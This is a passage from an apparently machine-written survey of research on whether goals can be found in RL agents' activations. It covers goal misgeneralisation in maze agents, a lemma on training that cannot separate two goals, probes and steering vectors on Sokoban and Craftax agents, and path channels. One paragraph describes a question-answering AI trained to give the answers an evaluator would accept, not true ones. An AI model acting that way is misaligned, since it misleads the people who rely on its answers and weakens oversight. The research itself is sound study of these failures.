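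| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Red diamond, then red cross | ¾ | ½ | ¼ |
| Red cross, then red diamond | ¾ | ¼ | ½ |

The agent keeps its old preference for diamonds, its preference for red gets stronger, and it learns less about crosses because red already predicts part of the reward. Reversing the training order swaps the values of diamond and cross. Brown and Young saw each of these effects in their real agents.

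The model, with 57 fitted parameters shared by all 298 agents, predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers the figure to 79.03%. These scores come from the data used for fitting, but the model's error was barely higher on training pipelines held out from the fit. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28%. A version that used both stages but not their order scored 87.10%, so the order effects are real but contribute little to the model's accuracy.

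Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed and used one network architecture, which is a significant gap given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found about seeds. The numbers in w summarise behaviour, and Brown and Young did not look for them in the activations. Still, 298 agents with different measured preferences would supply the varying labels that a probe needs.

### When training cannot separate two goals

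These regularities hold for particular training methods. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider what can go wrong if developers know nothing about which of the successful agents their training will produce. They mainly study how to train AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but one of their lemmas applies to goals in general. Let S be the set of conditions available in training, U the training objective and Ũ some other objective.

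- The training environment is *ambiguous* between U and Ũ if, in every condition in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both.
- Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if there is some condition in which every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U.
- An agent *goal misgeneralises* if it is optimal for U throughout S, but in new conditions is optimal for Ũ and scores very badly on U.

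According to the lemma, if the training environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and training may produce any agent that is optimal for U on S, then training may produce an agent that exhibits goal misgeneralisation.

The proof starts with an agent that is optimal for Ũ in all conditions. Because of the ambiguity, this agent is also optimal for U throughout S, so training may produce it. By divergence, it does very badly on U in some new condition. In the toy platform game, this agent is the one with m = 0, which always runs to the end wall.

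The lemma depends mainly on the assumption that training does not favour some successful agents over others, but real training does. In the textured mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, most seeds produced agents that preferred the yellow gem to the red line, and Brown and Young could predict many preferences in advance. The lemma shows that misgeneralization is possible but does not give its probability. It also sets no numerical threshold for "very badly" and requires agents to be exactly optimal. The theorem about rare distinguishing levels from Abdel Sadek and colleagues is closer to practice on this last point, since it covers agents that are only approximately optimal.

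Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to an AI system that answers questions and earns reward when an evaluator judges the answer correct. If the evaluator is always right in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training is ambiguous between "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator would accept", and may produce a system that does the second. A stronger result holds if the evaluator already makes predictable mistakes in training. In that case, under some technical conditions, every optimal system learns to match the evaluator.

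All of this concerns training that depends only on behaviour. Two agents that behave identically throughout S could still have different activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods might provide better feedback. That is a good reason to look inside agents, but the lemma does not guarantee that the difference could be read from their activations, linearly or otherwise.

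### Redesigning the environment

The lemma assumes that the training conditions are fixed. Work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour, shows that an experimenter who can create new conditions can learn much more about the agent's goals.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behaviour can fail to identify a reward. Some rewards differ only in their units or by a constant that the agent receives everywhere, so they lead to the same behaviour in every environment. No experiment can tell them apart, but the difference is unimportant. Other rewards fit the behaviour in one environment but would lead to different behaviour in another.

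In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. It might value only x, or it might also place a smaller value on a square y that lies along the way. Adding walls can show which is true. If the walls leave y 4 steps away and x 11 steps away, and the agent goes to y, it must value y. If each step of delay reduced a reward's value by a fifth, y would have to be worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21%) of x's value.

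If the experimenter can make any action lead to any state, a simple procedure recovers the whole reward function. The experimenter offers the agent choices between pairs of states, keeping the winners until only the best state remains, and finds the worst state in the same way. Then, for every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each experiment can test many states at once, so for d states and a precision of ε, the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε). For 100 states and a precision of 1%, about 20 experiments are enough.

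Real experimenters have less freedom to change the environment, but even moving walls helps them infer an agent's reward. Amin and Singh simulated agents on a 10 by 10 grid with one square worth 10 and five squares worth 1. When they used behaviour from a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5, even with the best of the standard methods they tried. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing two agents with the same reward in sufficiently different environments identifies the reward up to a constant.

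Designers can also choose levels during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an adversary that picks the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary will keep picking levels where the cheese is away from the corner. Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result against such an adversary is also within ε of optimal on any mix of the available levels. In their experiments, existing methods of this type reduced goal misgeneralization but did not always prevent it. The approach also requires a correct reward on the unusual levels, which designers may not have.

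Amin and Singh infer a goal from an agent's choices in redesigned environments by assuming that the agent acts optimally in each one, but trained networks often don't. Some of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents could no longer navigate when the line was blue. If an agent can't detect the red line, going to the gem doesn't show that it prefers the gem. The procedure also needs a fixed list of states to assign rewards to. If the list consists of "yellow gem" and "red line", the resulting values won't predict what the agent does when it meets a green line.

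Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much uncertainty remains when the experimenter cannot observe the new environment. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. An observer knows how well each works for the patients seen so far, and wants to predict the AI's choice for patients whose blood pressure another drug has set to a fixed level. Even if the AI is optimal and its goal is known, it could hold different beliefs about cause and effect that fit the same data. The advantage it sees in the second treatment over the first, on a scale from −1 to 1, could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so it could choose either. If the AI instead pursues a proxy that is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the true goal is, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. With no assumption about how the proxy relates to the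 true goal, the range is the entire scale, and past behaviour does not help predict the choice. Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range.

Probes could be most useful where an experimenter can't build the decisive environment, or can't risk letting the agent act in it. Before trusting a probe there, the experimenter would have to test it in environments where the agent's behaviour does reveal the target. A more modest test is to predict the agent's later path from its early activations. Suppose the first ten steps towards the cheese and towards the corner are the same. The agent's actions during those steps don't reveal which target it is pursuing, but its later path supplies a label that the probe can be tested against. Failure would be hard to interpret in the agents of Langosco and colleagues, because they have no memory and compute each action from the current image, so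 they may not settle on a target until the paths divide.

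## Linear probes on agents trained in games

Studies of the puzzle game Sokoban and the Minecraft-style game Craftax provide, respectively, some of the best evidence that linear probes can predict what an agent will do and one of the more instructive failures. Thomas Bush worked on both studies and used very similar tools in each, so the results probably differ because of the games, agents and labels.

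### Reading a plan in Sokoban

A Sokoban player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a careless push may leave a box stuck and the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues used boards of 8 by 8 squares with four boxes and four targets. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step.

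The agent was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design from 2019. It is model-free, meaning it has no built-in simulator for trying out moves. Its three recurrent layers each store 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the whole stack runs three times before each move. After 250 million steps of training, it solved 97.3% of new levels. It solves more of the difficult levels if researchers make it stand still for a few steps at the start, which suggests that it uses the time to plan.

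This memory is much easier to probe because it is divided by square. The same probe, with 160 weights, takes one square's memory as input and works for all 64 squares, so each board supplies 64 training examples.

Bush and colleagues probed for two properties of each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label is one of the four directions or "never". For the agent's own movements, about 80% of squares are labelled "never", so a useless probe that always gave that answer would still have high accuracy. They therefore used macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the five classes. The F1 score for a class such as "up" is high only if most of the probe's "up" answers are correct and it finds most of the true "up" squares. The probe that always answers "never" would have a macro F1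 of only about 0.18.

Averaging the class scores that Bush and colleagues report gives these results, with ranges across the three layers:

| What the probe reads | Agent's next approach | Next box push |
|---|---|---|
| Memory at one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Observation of one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Memory at 3 by 3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Observation of 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

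The one-square baseline is very weak because it receives only what the square holds, such as a wall, a box or a target, while the memory at that square can combine information from the whole board. The 3 by 3 baseline is fairer and scores twice as high, but still far below the probes on the memory. Those probes gain little from the extra squares, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at that square.

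A linear probe on the observation can't be expected to solve Sokoban, so the gap between its score and that of probes on the network's activations shows that the network computes something useful about its future moves. The gap doesn't show that training was needed for this, because there was no untrained network as a control. Bush and colleagues retrained their probes on copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million steps, and the scores rose mostly early in training. This partly makes up for the missing control, but the labels depend on the agent's behavior, which was also changing.

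Bush and colleagues also trained probes with 10,240 weights on the entire memory of a layer in the same network, to predict the agent's action 1 to 10 steps later. These probes only slightly outperformed the observation baseline, so Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent does not plan by storing a timed list of moves.

A linear probe would struggle here even if the plan on the board were perfect. To get the next move from the plan, the probe would have to find the agent's square and read the direction stored for that square. This means multiplying "the agent is here" by "the plan here points up" for each square and adding up the results. A weighted sum can't multiply two activations, as in the example where the goal was the product ab. An experimenter who had probed only for the timed actions might have concluded that the agent had no linearly readable plan.

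### Steering the Sokoban agent

To test whether the agent used the plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector at the squares along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the agent's own path and 200 to test the path of a box. As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length.

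| Layer | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's path, probe vectors | Box's path, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's path, but their results varied widely. In layer 3, the five random probes had a mean success rate of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of them must have succeeded on more than 60% of levels. Apparently, some arbitrary disturbances along the short route are enough to stop the agent from taking it. The box results in layer 3 are harder to explain this way.

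Another experiment gives stronger support for the causal claim because it improved the agent's play instead of worsening it. The experiment used levels in which the agent tends to push a nearby box onto a target immediately, blocking a corridor it needs to enter later. The agent solved none of 200 such levels unaided, but it solved most of them when given time to think. Adding probe vectors that represented stepping into the corridor, or pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels it otherwise failed.

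The layer where a probe is most accurate isn't always the best place to intervene. Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC with nine layers that runs once per move. Probes read its box plans somewhat better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but editing the plans worked much better at layer 6. In a 24-block network without recurrence, edits were very successful at the first block, although probes were more accurate at later blocks. Accurate probes may be reading a copy of a plan that the agent has already acted on elsewhere in the network.

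All these results concern a plan for reaching fixed targets. Every level has the same objective, so there is no varying label for "what the agent wants", just as there was none for the constant m in the toy platform game. The probes can show which way a box will go, but not whether the agent values boxes on targets or something else that always accompanies them in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues say that they assumed the concepts were linear, so the high scores are evidence of a usable linear code but don't show how much a nonlinear probe would add.

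### Harder levels and the next target

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) probed another DRC of the same basic design. They trained it for about 2 billion steps and tested it on standard levels from the hardest set instead of handmade ones. One of their probes predicts which target the agent will fill next. Filling that target is still a subgoal within a fixed objective, but predicting it comes closer than predicting a path to showing which target the agent is pursuing.

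Their edit changes the activations as little as possible. If p is the probe's weight vector for the desired answer and α is the score they want it to reach, the new activations are

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − p · h) / ‖p‖²

where ‖p‖² is the squared length of p. If the score is already above α, nothing changes. Otherwise the edit raises it to exactly α. For the direction probes, they also set the scores of the competing answers to zero. They then counted how often the agent's action changed as intended.

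| What the probe predicts | F1 | Intended change in action |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next move | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

The box plan again has a clear effect. Some failures seem to occur because the agent avoids pushing a box where it would get stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without trapping the box, though three attempts also give more chances to succeed.

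Differences between the experiments may explain why the figure for the agent's own direction is low when success rates in the handmade levels were above 90%. Bush and colleagues repeatedly edited a whole route in levels built around a choice between two paths. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, and they suspect that contradictory information at other squares sometimes interfered. In a simple level of their own with two equally good paths, the agent-direction vectors did determine which path the agent took. Their explanation is that the agent mainly follows its plan for the boxes and uses its plan for its own movements as a secondary guide.

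The target result is the most relevant to locating goals, and it is discouraging. An F1 of 54.3% means that the activations carry some linearly readable information about the next target, but editing that information hardly ever redirects the agent. Perhaps the network never selects a target as such, and the "next target" is just where the box paths end. Or it may store the selection across many squares, so that changing one does little. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

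Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for the values of competing plans. A probe on a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance in the critic's output, but they think it may have been counting the squares the agent still had to cross, a number that almost determines the value in Sokoban. Probes on individual squares explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and they found no separate values for competing plans when they inspected these probes' output.

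### Searching for goals in Craftax

Bush's later study, *Searching for Goals*, investigated whether an agent's current goal could be found and replaced. Craftax seems better suited to this question than Sokoban, since the agent might be doing many different things. The agent moves around a two-dimensional world where it must survive, fight monsters, gather resources and craft tools, and it earns reward for a series of increasingly complex achievements. It was a transformer with about 5 million weights and a memory of past observations, trained for 1 billion steps.

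Bush trained linear probes to predict several goals that the agent might be pursuing, including intermediate ones. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because a player's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Adding the probe vectors to the activations also did not make the agent pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked much better. Bush trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and penalised weight changes so that few weights would change much. He then copied the most-changed weights back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fully retrained copy on the new reward. The resulting agents included ones that hunt cows, craft torches or build bridges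 across water.

*Searching for Goals* concludes that the agent has "goal-conditioned reflexes" that can be strengthened separately, and that it does not appear to represent explicit goals. On this view, retraining the agent to gather coal only strengthens its existing coal-gathering responses. Bush found no general mechanism that could be directed toward an arbitrary goal, and describes the evidence from the weights as inconclusive.

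### What the Craftax result rules out

The activation probe and the observation baseline performed equally well, which is only weak evidence against explicit goals. If the agent had an internal variable for "hunt the cow" and computed it from the observation by a simple rule, a probe on the observation could learn the same rule and match the activation probe.

Even if the agent kept a goal in memory, a probe on its activations might not beat the baseline by much, as with the remembered cues in the earlier coin-or-corner example. A more informative test would use only frames where the observation leaves the choice open, such as when coal and a cow are equally close and the agent needs both. If the activations still didn't predict where the agent went, Bush's interpretation would be much stronger.

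The labels could also be wrong. Bush chose goals that make sense to a human player, but the agent may divide up its activities differently. The choice of labels mattered in his Sokoban work, where probes on one network succeeded with directions for each square and did poorly with timed actions. But wrong labels are a better explanation for the failure to steer than for the tie, because any label that the observation predicts almost perfectly will produce a tie, whether or not the agent uses it.

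Nonlinear encoding is a poor explanation for the tie. The linear probes on the activations predicted the labels with high accuracy, so a nonlinear probe would have had little room to improve on them. A nonlinear code might explain why steering failed, if the agent acted on another representation of the goal that adding a vector could not change properly. The study used only linear probes and gives no evidence for such a code.

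Steering can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Circumstances predict the labels so well that the probe's vector could represent any of several features that accompany a goal, such as being short of food, rather than the feature that makes the agent act. The edit may also be too weak. In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues had to multiply the probe vectors by four to steer the nine-layer DRC and the network without recurrence.

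The idea that the goals are in the weights, at least in a loose sense, fits the results best. The Craftax agent's weights could fix the relative strength of its tendencies, much as m fixed the target in the toy platform game. However, the transplants don't show that the weights held goals beforehand. The extra training might have built new responses, and few changes would have been needed because the agent already knew how to find cows and craft torches. Nearly all the new rewards were for things that are useful in the ordinary game. Retraining the agent on a pointless objective that it had no reason to learn before would help test this. If 500 weights were again enough, the small number would be weak evidence about goals in the original agent.

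The transplants also do not establish that the agent has only reflexes. A reflex to attack nearby cows and a goal of finding cows could both earn a high score in a world with plenty of cows. They would produce different behavior if no cows were in sight, or if the only route to one led away from it at first.

The most likely explanation for the probing result is therefore that the labels were too easy to predict from the observation, which made the comparison uninformative. Whether the agent represents goals remains open.

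### Subgoals that the observation does not reveal

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) avoided this ceiling with a grid world where the observation doesn't include the task. The 7 by 7 grid has eight coloured squares and four walls. Each task is to visit six colours in a particular order, which consists of three subgoals of two colours each, drawn from four possible subgoals. The researchers generated paths with an expert program and trained a six-layer transformer to predict the next action and observation, without rewards or goal labels.

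The transformer was pretrained on behaviour data, not by reinforcement learning, and the subgoals belonged to the expert whose moves it was predicting. A probe on it therefore tests whether a network can infer another agent's subgoal from that agent's behaviour, rather than finding a goal that the network itself learned from reward.

Linear probes for the current subgoal were about 30% accurate in the early layers and about 50% accurate from roughly the middle of the network onward, where guessing would give 25%. The probes put more probability on the correct subgoal as the expert's moves supplied more evidence. Even an ideal observer can't know where the expert is going before it has moved, so an accuracy of 50% doesn't mean that the network encodes the subgoal partly nonlinearly.

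Some of the improvement may have come from the structure of the tasks. In Kobayashi and colleagues' list of training tasks, each subgoal is followed by one of only two others. An observer who remembered only the last completed subgoal could guess the next one correctly half the time, and the first one a quarter of the time. If all tasks are equally common and all subgoals take equally long, the observer would be right about 42% of the time without using any of the expert's moves towards the current subgoal. The middle layers do better than this, but not by a wide margin. A baseline that knew the previous subgoal would have been a useful control.

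The evidence from controlling the network is more impressive. For each subgoal, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a matrix U that changes the activations e at one layer to e + Ue. Switching between these matrices in the right order made the network complete a sequence of twelve colours, twice as long as any in its training and with subgoals in new combinations. This worked best in the middle of the network, even though the subgoal could still be read from later layers. As in Sokoban, information may be readable at a layer that is too late to influence behaviour. But training a matrix to produce a behaviour is a much more powerful edit than adding a probe's vector, so the success does not show that the network uses the direction the probe found.

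### Game state, and the missing tests on wrong goals

None of these studies directly compared linear and nonlinear probes, but *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) did so for two world models, which are networks that simulate a game by predicting what the player will see next. IRIS is a transformer, and DIAMOND is a network that generates images by removing noise. Zhang probed every layer for quantities such as the positions of the ball and paddles in the Atari games Breakout and Pong, training both a linear probe and a small neural network for each quantity. The small networks explained only marginally more of the variance than the linear probes. Shifting the activations along the linear probes' directions also produced correlated changes in the models' predictions.

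These results are good evidence that the networks encode game state approximately linearly, but they provide much less evidence about goals. The ball's position is the kind of information an agent would need whatever its goal, and a world model does not choose actions.

Linear probes may recover less from networks that choose actions. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) reports that they recovered the game state poorly from agents trained by reinforcement learning for 50 million frames, compared with the paper's baselines. The paper describes this as a first attempt that needs thorough investigation with other agents. The low scores could mean that an agent trained only for reward discards details that a simulator has to keep, or that it encodes them nonlinearly.

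Very few studies, even from 2025 and 2026, have probed game-playing agents whose goals are known to misgeneralize. The Sokoban agents pursued the objective their designers intended, as far as anyone can tell, and the Craftax study did not start with an agent shown to have learned the wrong goal. The transformer in the grid world imitated successful experts. Linear probes have had some success at reading plans and subgoals, but researchers have therefore barely tested whether they can tell an intended goal from a proxy. The best-studied candidate for such a test is the maze network of Mini and colleagues, and most of the evidence about it comes from examining and editing its channels.

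## Editing activations in maze and Sokoban agents

The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others, so its label varies, unlike that of the Sokoban agents. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese at a random spot within the top right 5 by 5 squares. Heading for the corner brought the agent close to the reward, but it still had to find the cheese, so one would expect its activations to contain the cheese's position. It is less obvious whether editing that position would change where the agent goes.

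### Predicting which goal wins

Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the corner region and the maze had a *decision square*, a junction where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

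- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner
- the number of steps from the junction to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when any of these was larger. The regression eliminates about 38% of the errors the constant guess makes. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because the agent samples its actions from the probabilities the network computes.

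The effect of straight-line distance from the junction is odd, because only the number of steps should matter to an agent trying to reach its reward quickly. Mini and colleagues suggest that cheese attracts the agent more when it is visually close. The evidence is fairly thin. The straight-line distance and the number of steps from the junction have a correlation of 0.89, and dropping the straight-line distance lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. In similar regressions on 13 networks with different training regions for the cheese, the coefficient for straight-line distance had the expected sign in nine, was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one.

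Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. The regression shows that whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner depends on the layout of the maze. But a single rule that weighs distances against each other would make that choice just as predictable as two competing goals would. In a few mazes the agent goes to neither place, which doesn't fit either account well.

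These figures also set a demanding baseline for probes. Three distances measured on a map of the maze predict the agent's target with more than 80% accuracy, so a probe that reached 80% from the agent's activations would fall below the baseline. Mini and colleagues looked for the cheese's position in the activations and then edited it, but they did not train a probe to predict the agent's target.

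### Eleven channels that track the cheese

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map of the maze. When Mini and colleagues moved the cheese, a patch of distinctive activations moved with it in eleven of these channels. Channel 55, for example, has positive values around the cheese's location. The researchers chose the channels by eye, so they could have missed others that encode the cheese's position less visibly.

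Nothing here suggests that a linear probe would have trouble. It could detect whether the cheese is at a given place by reading channel 55's activation there, which is a weighted sum with a single nonzero weight. The information is distributed in that eleven maps each show roughly the same thing, whereas in the earlier example with units x + y and x − y, neither unit was enough by itself.

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had less success with a method that looks for categories. They treated each position in a layer as a point, with one coordinate per channel, and grouped similar points. In the network's first layer, most groups had a recognisable meaning, such as a type of corner. In the layer with channel 55, one standard clustering method put many positions into one large group and each remaining position in its own group. This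 is consistent with a linear code, because a quantity that varies smoothly need not form clusters.

To test whether the agent uses the eleven channels, Mini and colleagues ran the network on maze B, saved the channels' activations, and pasted them into a run on maze A. If the channels affect behaviour only by encoding the cheese's position, pasting from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behaviour, even if the walls differ. Pasting from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved.

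Across 200 mazes, swapping in the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. The action also changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, so the channels affect behaviour through something besides the cheese's position. The 60% of swaps that left the action unchanged when the cheese was elsewhere are not necessarily failures, because the new position may lie down the same corridor as the old one, or so far from the corner that the agent would ignore real cheese there too.

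A broader measure gave weaker results. For 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues computed the average change in the action probabilities over all open squares, and compared the eleven channels with eleven others picked at random:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

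The cheese's position makes a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as it should. But about 70% of their effect remains when the cheese is in the same place, and that remainder is larger than the effect of swapping random channels. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the cheese's position matters less than they would expect if the channels carried only that information. They suggest that they may have picked channels that influence actions unusually strongly in general. The average also includes many corridor squares where the agent has no real choice, which dilutes any effect on its goal.

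### Moving the target with one activation

In their best-known experiment, Mini and colleagues changed one of the layer's 32,768 activations, setting an entry of channel 55 to +5.5, and let the rest of the network run normally. The agent often walked to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had tuned the value by hand on one maze, and it is far outside the normal range, since the channel is usually at about 0.6 where the cheese is.

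To measure how well this worked across a whole maze, they targeted every open square in turn and scored the shortest path to it from the start. If π₁, π₂, …, πₜ are the probabilities that the agent takes each of the t correct steps, then the score is

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the step probabilities, so long paths don't score lower just for being long. A path can score high even if the agent rarely follows it, so the score is not a success rate. For example, if the agent takes 19 steps of a 20-step path with probability 0.99 each, but makes the correct turn at one junction with probability 0.001, the path scores 0.70. The agent follows the whole path less than once in a thousand attempts.

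In 13 by 13 mazes with the cheese removed, the edit to channel 55 had an average score of 0.647 over all squares. Setting one activation to +1.0 in each of the eleven channels raised the average to 0.695. This edit adds a total activation of 11, twice as much as the single-channel edit, but the larger total does not explain the improvement, because stronger edits to channel 55 alone still scored lower. The eleven channels evidently do not all affect behaviour in the same way.

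Edits worked best for squares near the route from the agent's starting point in the bottom left to the top right corner. For squares far from this route, editing seven of the channels gave lower scores than for squares near it, but still higher scores than the unedited network's.

Putting real cheese on the target square gave higher scores than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms for finding cheese, outside the eleven channels. This is plausible, but the edit also only crudely imitates the effect of real cheese on those channels. It adds a single spike instead of the usual pattern, and the 16 by 16 map does not line up exactly with the game's 25 by 25 grid. A cleaner test would paste in all eleven maps from a run with real cheese on the target square. If the agent still went there less often than it goes to real cheese, the rest of the effect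 would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

This agent does not always go to real cheese, and it sometimes ignores the edited location too. The channels therefore seem to hold the position of a candidate target. After an edit, the agent acts roughly as if the cheese had moved, but it may not pursue it. Nobody has shown that the same channels also contain the choice between cheese and corner. An agent with more targets may not have channels dedicated to a single target. According to *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, an agent that collects three keys in a fixed order uses the same channels for every key, with activation levels that depend on which key is the target.

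### Vectors that work in one direction

Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square both times, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get what they called the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector when the mouse is at the starting square must reproduce the activations for the maze without cheese. They also subtracted it when the mouse was at every other square, where the activations are different and the edit could fail.

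Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent ignore the cheese in most mazes. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random changes of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent. Adding the vector had almost no effect on how often the agent sought the cheese.

The top right vector has the opposite asymmetry. Mini and colleagues computed it by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. Turner, who supervised the project, says in a separate account that he does not know why.

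If each vector measured the agent's motivation on a single linear scale, adding and subtracting it should change the agent's behavior in opposite directions. Suppose the log-odds of going to the cheese (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of going to the probability of not going) change in proportion to the amount of cheese vector added. The fall from 0.81 to 0.03 lowers the log-odds by about 4.9. Adding the vector should raise them by the same amount, so a 30% chance of going to the cheese should rise to about 98%. This doesn't happen, and a ceiling on probabilities cannot explain why, because the probability has plenty of room to rise in many mazes.

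A better explanation for the cheese vector is that subtracting it hides the cheese from the network. Mini and colleagues found that a vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, as expected if the vector encodes cheese at a particular location rather than a general desire for cheese. Adding the vector may have no effect when the network already detects the cheese. The explanation is incomplete, since in a few mazes the agent behaves differently after the subtraction than when the cheese is absent. Turner also found that adding the vector increased cheese-seeking in one maze for a network whose training region was 6 by 6 squares.

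It would be a mistake to treat this asymmetry as evidence that the goal is encoded nonlinearly. Suppose one unit's activation c is 1 if there is cheese and 0 otherwise, and later layers use

min(c, 1) = 1 − max(0, 1 − c)

which an ordinary network can compute easily. Subtracting 1 from c when there is cheese changes the result from 1 to 0, so the cheese disappears. Adding 1 makes c equal to 2, but the result is still 1. A linear probe on c would be perfect all the same. The top right vector could work in the opposite way if later layers used max(0, r) for some quantity r that is normally near zero, while other mechanisms were responsible for most of the agent's tendency to go to the corner. Either way, the nonlinearity would be in what the network does with the information after this layer. These are only possible explanations, and no experiment has tested them.

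Applying the top right vector to other mazes helps show whether the agent is heading for the corner or just tends to go up and right. When Turner applied the vector from one maze to a second, the agent went to the second maze's top right corner. In a third maze, it seemed to go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. Vectors from small mazes sometimes drew the agent to the middle of larger ones. These mixed results make it hard to say that the vector represents the corner itself. The vector also contains everything else that changed in the activations when the researchers removed walls to open the path.

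Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top right vector produced both effects at once. This surprised Mini and colleagues, since training had not prepared the network for such changes. The two effects apparently don't interfere much with each other in this layer, though the main evidence is a small number of mazes.

### Path channels in Sokoban

The Sokoban agent's plan can also be read from individual channels. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 memory channels of the network that Taufeeque's team had probed in 2024. They found 59 *path channels*, which store the plan. Of these, 20 are for box movements, 10 are for agent movements, and 29 combine several directions.

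A typical path channel is a map of the board for one direction. If a "right" channel for boxes is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box on that square to the right. If the agent plans to push a box down twice and then right twice, the "down" channel is active at the first two squares of the box's path and the "right" channel at the next two. Following the active directions from the box to the target gives the plan.

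This scheme would fail if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions, so the network uses separate channels for different time horizons. Short-term channels cover about the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover roughly steps 10 to 50. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first has happened, and then the short-term channel stores it.

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out much of how the network builds these paths. Some of its weights start short segments next to boxes and targets, and others extend the segments one square at a time until they meet. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and cancel it. To test this, they found cases where part of a plan lost more than half its activation next to a square with a negative activation, and made the negative activation positive. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of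 cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They expected the short-term figure to be lower because negative activations in those channels also help to choose between competing directions.

In another experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the agent depends on the stored plan. At each step, they set the remembered values of some channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current observation. This erases what those channels carried over from earlier steps but leaves the computation within each step intact.

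| Channels erased | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |

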